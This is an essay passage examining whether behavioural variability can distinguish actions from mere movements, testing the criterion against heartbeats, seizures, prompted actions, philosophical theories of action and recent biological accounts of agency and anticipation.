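Deciding whether a machine could be an agent requires some idea of what distinguishes actions from other movements, which philosophers have mostly studied in people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the usual contrast. Someone who raises an arm to reach for a book is acting, but if another person lifts their wrist, or a muscle spasm raises the arm, something is merely happening to them. The lifted wrist is not self-generated, because another person's muscles supply the energy. But the spasm uses the body's own energy and may have no outside trigger, so self-generated activity distinguishes the reach from the lifted wrist but not from the spasm.

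### Activity that nobody performs

The heart is probably the most awkward case for the criterion, because it passes nearly every test, yet people don't beat their hearts in the way they clap their hands. Its own pacemaker cells start each beat, and it keeps beating after surgeons cut its nerves for a transplant. The intervals between beats also vary, even in a room where nothing changes. If they have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds and an observer sorts them into 10-millisecond bins, their entropy is about 4.4 bits. The variability falls during exercise, so it depends on circumstances. The heart also serves an end by varied means, since it speeds up when someone stands and their blood pressure drops, which helps restore the pressure.

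An epileptic seizure is a simpler counterexample. Brembs accepts that the person isn't responsible for the convulsions. But a seizure without an outside trigger has no sufficient causes outside the body, so by his definition the person is still its agent, which few people would accept.

The word "sufficient" is also a problem. A tap on the tendon is not sufficient for a knee jerk, because the leg also needs working nerves, so on a literal reading people are the agents of their knee jerks. Brembs presumably means that the tap is sufficient given a normal body in any of its usual states. That comes close to saying that the kick has no residual variability, which makes the definition a matter of degree.

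Tics are a less clear case than seizures. Many people with Tourette's syndrome feel an urge before a tic and can hold it back for a while. In 2004 Douglas Woods and Michael Himle reported that four children with the syndrome suppressed their tics better when they earned tokens for tic-free intervals than when they were only told to stop. Tics can therefore respond to consequences, as a pigeon's pecks do, and may be partly voluntary.

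### Actions that something prompts

Many actions have an obvious trigger. A fielder catches a ball because someone hit it, and a pupil says "56" because a teacher asked for seven times eight. If the pupil knows the answer, the question accounts for nearly all the variability in what they say, much as a light accounts for the reflex device's behaviour. The easy donations in Maoz and colleagues' experiment were similarly predictable.

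The ball doesn't make anyone catch it, since a passer-by might let it drop, but this only places the agency earlier, when the fielder decided to play. The catch is also something the fielder does, though during the game it may be about as predictable as a reflex.

Prompted behaviour can still be unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions jazz improvisation and conversation as cases in which people respond to each other without planning what they do. A phrase on the piano may trigger a saxophonist's answer, but even the pianist may be unable to predict what that answer will be. A defender of the criterion could therefore drop the requirement that nothing triggers the behaviour and keep the one about variability, which would count the saxophonist as an agent but still exclude the pupil.

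### Reasons and guidance

Most philosophers would say the catch is an action because the fielder means to catch the ball. This idea is the core of what the encyclopedia calls the standard conception, which derives from work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. It holds that intentional action is more basic than action, and that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. On one version, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is something the person did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light".

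On the standard theory of action, an event is an intentional action if the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause it in the right way. The theory does not require the chain of causes to start inside the person. A teacher's question, for example, can cause a pupil's wish to answer, which then causes the answer.

The words "in the right way" are included because of cases like one Davidson described in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He realises that he could loosen his grip, and this thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers have found it hard to say what is missing. The case shows that a movement can be self-generated, and even caused by the person's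 own reasons, without being an action.

It is widely agreed that an agent must initiate its actions, but this does not by itself support the criterion. Supporters of the standard theory take initiation to mean causation by the agent's own desires or intentions, which may themselves be responses to stimuli. Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and others hold that an agent can also act spontaneously, for no reason and without a prior intention. Their view is closer to Heisenberg's "initiating activity", but an act done for no reason can still be a response to a stimulus, as when a person laughs for no reason at an ordinary noise.

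Harry Frankfurt objected in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that the standard theory looks for what makes a movement an action in the events before it. He thought it lay in how the person is related to the movement while it is happening. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* quotes him as saying that what matters is whether the movements are "under the person's guidance". This means that the person is ready to correct the movement if something interferes, whether or not they ever do. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never intervene, but the car is still under the driver's guidance.

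Frankfurt denied that this requires any special human faculty. A walking spider is moving its legs, whereas a spider whose legs someone pulls with strings is not. He thought this was the same contrast as between raising an arm and having it lifted. His account also handles the heart fairly well, because a mechanism in the body, not the person, corrects a drop in blood pressure. The account then depends on saying which mechanisms count as the person, and Frankfurt said little about that.

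Guidance may also be too weak a condition for agency. If a physiotherapist gently moves a patient's arm, the patient could stop the movement at any time, but the physiotherapist is the one moving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, supporters of the standard theory have also answered Frankfurt by arguing that intentions can guide a movement as well as start it.

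The table compares the three accounts on some of these cases.

| Movement | No present trigger | Done for a reason | Under guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Yes | No | No |
| Seizure without an outside trigger | Yes | No | No |
| Catching a ball | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drumming one's fingers idly | Usually | Doubtful | Yes |
| A fly's turn in the white cylinder | Yes | Disputed | Probably |

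The standard conception is least convincing in the last two rows. Davidson thought that only beings with language have beliefs and desires in the relevant sense, so on his view the fly doesn't act at all. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Treating the standard theory as an account of one kind of agency among several avoids this difficulty, and is reasonable according to the encyclopedia. Rigato (2019), in *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It*, instead arranges human behaviour along a range from automatic movements to rational decisions, according to what each is like for the person. That helps with finger-drumming but not with the fly, which can't report its experience.

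### Agency as a capacity

Brembs has a good answer to the fielder and the pupil, because his claim is about what an animal can do. He says the potential to behave variably gives animals choices, and he expects them to respond efficiently when the situation calls for it. A basketball player practises free throws until they hardly vary. On this reading, the player has achieved that consistency by regulating how much the throws vary, so it doesn't count against the player's agency.

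Some of his evidence for the capacity is weaker. In 1967 the geneticist Seymour Benzer described putting flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other. Most of them ran to the light, but not every fly did so every time. He separated the flies that had run from those that had not and tested both groups again, and the same percentage ran in each. The variation must therefore have been within each fly, not between flies that always ran and flies that never did. Benzer concluded that each fly "will make its own decision". But noisy reflex devices that each turned towards the light 90% of the time would give the same result.

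Brembs also cites experiments on nervous systems removed from leeches. The same electrical stimulus sometimes produced the pattern of nerve activity for swimming and sometimes the one for crawling. Sensations from the body could not have caused the difference, so this is stronger evidence of an internal source than the fly in the white cylinder provides. But it is poor evidence of agency, because the isolated tissue had nothing to gain from swimming or crawling.

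Some philosophers have defended Brembs. Schetz, in *Między koniecznością a wyborem* ("Between necessity and choice"), argues that Brembs's model describes a rudimentary form of free will, which even organisms with only rudimentary consciousness could have. However, the capacity reading can't distinguish an agent's actions from its other movements, even if it identifies which animals are agents. A person having a seizure still has the general capacity to vary and regulate their behaviour, but they aren't exercising it.

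Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, avoid resting everything on spontaneity. They want to show how a whole organism, and not just some part of it, can be the cause of what it does, and they propose eight conditions:

1. Thermodynamic autonomy: a boundary, such as a cell membrane, lets the system stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
2. Persistence: the system lasts long enough to have effects.
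3. Endogenous activity: it starts its own actions, at least to some degree.
4. Holistic integration: its parts work together so closely that no one part can take the credit.
5. Low-level indeterminacy: the physical details do not completely fix what happens next.
6. Multiple realisability: different physical arrangements can amount to the same state of the whole system.
7. Historicity: the system's past helps explain why it responds as it does.
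8. Agent-level normativity: things can go well or badly for the system as a whole.

Each condition is necessary and comes in degrees, and the conditions are meant to justify calling something an agent only when combined. The third is needed because a boundary keeps out some influences, but the rest might still control the system. Potter and Mitchell say that an agent's behaviour should not be predictable from external states alone. In the terms used here, its residual variability must be above zero. This is a weaker requirement than that behaviour vary more than its stimuli, and both the noisy reflex device and the counter would meet it.

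Their evidence also concerns activity more than unpredictability. Circuits called central pattern generators produce the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying in almost all animals, and brain scans suggest that a task typically adds only 1 to 2% to the background activity of the relevant areas. But a rhythm generated entirely from inside can still be predictable. The heart meets the third condition for this reason, but the fourth might exclude it because a small group of cells sets its pace. The same reasoning could exclude a seizure that starts in one small area of the brain. This reasoning would have to allow for degrees, because deliberate movements also depend more on some parts of the brain than on others.

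Helen Steward starts from the idea that animals are self-movers, but she doesn't think self-movement is enough for agency. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she says that an agent can move its body, is a centre of some kind of subjectivity, has at least rudimentary intentional states (states directed at something, such as wanting food), and settles some questions about how its body will move. An agent can settle a question only if the answer is still open. She describes agency as a two-way power, meaning an animal that can act can also refrain. This excludes the heart, which can't refrain from its next beat, and includes the fielder, who could have let the ball drop. The power to refrain gives an observer little to measure, because an animal that could have refrained may never do so.

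### Causes before the test began

Steward's view conflicts with determinism, which says that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, whatever started a fly's turn had earlier causes going back to before the fly hatched. Everything the fly does would be settled before it does it, and every internal cause would ultimately have external causes.

Brembs agrees that it would make no sense to assign behaviour to an organism if one could trace it back to the origin of the universe. He replies that the world isn't deterministic, because quantum events include real chance. But a chance event inside the fly would break the chain of causes without making the turn the fly's own, which is why Farnsworth's conditions for agency exclude random causes.

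A better reply is that the criterion concerns present stimuli. It distinguishes a fly that turns in an unchanging cylinder from one that turns because a stripe has moved, and this difference would remain even if both turns had causes a million years old. Potter and Mitchell similarly say that outside events can influence an organism without determining what it does, because the effect of those events depends on what is already going on inside it. The objection is even less of a problem for the standard theory, which only requires that the agent's reasons cause the action, whatever caused the reasons.

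This reply defends the criterion against the objection from determinism, but it also limits what the criterion can show. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, memorises the results, and the next day sits in a quiet room and presses left or right to match them. An observer would measure 1 bit of residual variability per press and find no stimulus that explains it, even though the coin, which is external to the person, fixed the whole sequence. The presses are still the person's actions, because the person is carrying out a plan. A machine that had stored the same tosses would produce identical behaviour without a plan, so when and where the variation originated doesn't settle whether anyone is acting.

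### Agency in every organism

Biologists who use the criterion usually want it to apply far beyond humans, but some of their colleagues doubt that the word "agency" helps. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, criticise the idea that all organisms, with or without a nervous system, have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither natural selection nor ordinary mechanisms can explain. They find no empirical evidence that this idea could advance experimental research, and they think complex feedback mechanisms, which evolve through natural selection, better explain the same phenomena. They also argue that attributing a goal explains nothing unless one can detect the goal independently of the behaviour's outcome. Otherwise, it would be circular to say that a cell swam to food because it had the goal of reaching food.

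Ball argues in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that it is a category error to treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanations, because agency is a phenomenon that needs such an explanation. Photosynthesis can be described as molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, but nobody rejects the concept for that reason. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not when a particular fox will give up or which way the hare will turn. That depends on things like hunger, fatigue and the terrain, and Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals combine these factors.

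Ball is right that something can be real and also have a mechanism. But biologists can measure photosynthesis before they understand it, for example by how much oxygen a leaf gives off, and the dispute is partly about whether agency has any such measure. Ball calls the point about detecting goals a good one. He answers that decision-making circuits in the fox's brain govern the chase, and that researchers can study those circuits whether or not the fox succeeds. He also counts a virus that infects bacteria as pursuing a goal, and his answer works less well in that case.

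Ball goes further and suggests that nobody has ever seen movements like those in Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 film, in which simple shapes seem to chase and fight, without some goal-directedness behind them. This looks wrong for chasing alone. In 2020 Caleb Meredith, Lauren Zarzar and colleagues reported that when they put droplets of two different oils in soapy water, one kind chased the other. Oil passed unevenly between the droplets, and the resulting differences in surface tension propelled both. The film shows more than a chase, but these droplets lacked the feedback between sensing and propulsion that Ball expected such movements to need.

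Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, hold that there is no life without agency, the opposite of DiFrisco and Gawne's position. They define agency as an organism's autonomous activity in maintaining its life functions, defending its relative independence and operating in its environment. This includes metabolism, plant growth and the heartbeat. They estimate, for instance, that a resting person's cells turn over about 1.7 kilograms of ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells, every hour. They distinguish four levels above this basic one, the highest being the pursuit of goals that the organism has conceived in advance.

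On this definition, the heartbeat counts as agency instead of being a counterexample. A seizure presumably still doesn't count, because it maintains nothing. This is consistent, but it changes the meaning of "agency", which now covers both what people do and what goes on in them. We then need the higher levels to distinguish the two, as the word itself used to. The criterion of variability also fits the basic level badly. One of their examples is a cell that keeps its membrane at the right fluidity by building in different fats as the membrane hardens or softens. This is control, like keeping a knot above a dot, but the more successful it is, the less the membrane's fluidity varies.

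### What variability could detect

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to meet the demand for measurements by separating properties that others call agency. A system is autonomous if it rebuilds the parts and boundaries that keep it going. It is goal-directed if it tends towards states in which it can survive. It is an agent if it also maintains and revises an internal structure that adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen. A further condition, open-endedness, requires the system to change its own range of possible actions rather than only choose within it. They present a preliminary set of signatures for these conditions.

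Variability is almost useless as a measure of autonomy. The relevant measure is the share of its "interpreters" that a system makes or maintains itself. Interpreters are parts such as the receptors that connect a chemical signal to a response. The dice device makes none of its own parts, so it would score zero despite its 2 bits per move. To test a real organism, researchers would have to disrupt a part and see whether the organism restores it. Testing for goal-directedness also requires disturbing the system, and a thermostat would still fail because someone else chose its target.

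The reflex device scores higher than the dice device on one of the signatures of agency. This signature is the average of how much information present sensing gives about later action and how much present action gives about later sensing. Suppose the reflex device turns one step after each light, and ignore its internal state. Its sensing gives 1 bit of information about its next move and its moves give none about the next light, so it scores 0.5 bits. The dice device scores zero. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't regard this signature as sufficient, because engineered control systems can also score highly.

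The signature for anticipation is more closely related to variability. Let *B* be the system's behaviour, *C* everything an observer knows about its stimuli, surroundings, history and present condition, and *M* the internal variables that may represent future possibilities. The index is the improvement in predicting *B* when the observer also learns *M*. If one measures the quality of prediction by the entropy that remains, this becomes

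anticipation index = *H*(*B*|*C*) − *H*(*B*|*C*,*M*)

Entropy is never negative, so the index can't exceed *H*(*B*|*C*), the residual variability for an observer who also knows the system's history. Residual variability is therefore an upper limit on anticipation. For the counter this limit is zero, because its next move can be predicted from its past moves. For the dice device the limit is 2 bits. If the device throws a real die, its index is zero, because nothing inside it predicts the throw. If a pseudo-random generator supplies its moves and *M* includes the generator's memory, the index rises to 2 bits, although the device anticipates nothing. To guard against such cases, López-Díaz and Gershenson also require that disrupting *M* makes the system worse at acting to preserve itself.

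Suppose a squirrel buries nuts every autumn because it anticipates the winter, but an observer can predict this exactly from the length of the day and what the squirrel did last year. The index of self-generated activity is then zero, however much the squirrel's brain represents the coming cold. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would follow from different actions. By that definition the squirrel could still be an agent, because an animal with this ability could be entirely predictable if it always picked the best option.

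López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish their signature of open-endedness from "mere behavioral variability". They count only new links between sensing and action that recur in repeated trials, depend on changes the system itself maintains, and give it more ways to survive. If a poisoned animal thrashed in ways it never had before, its behaviour would become much more variable but would not meet these criteria.
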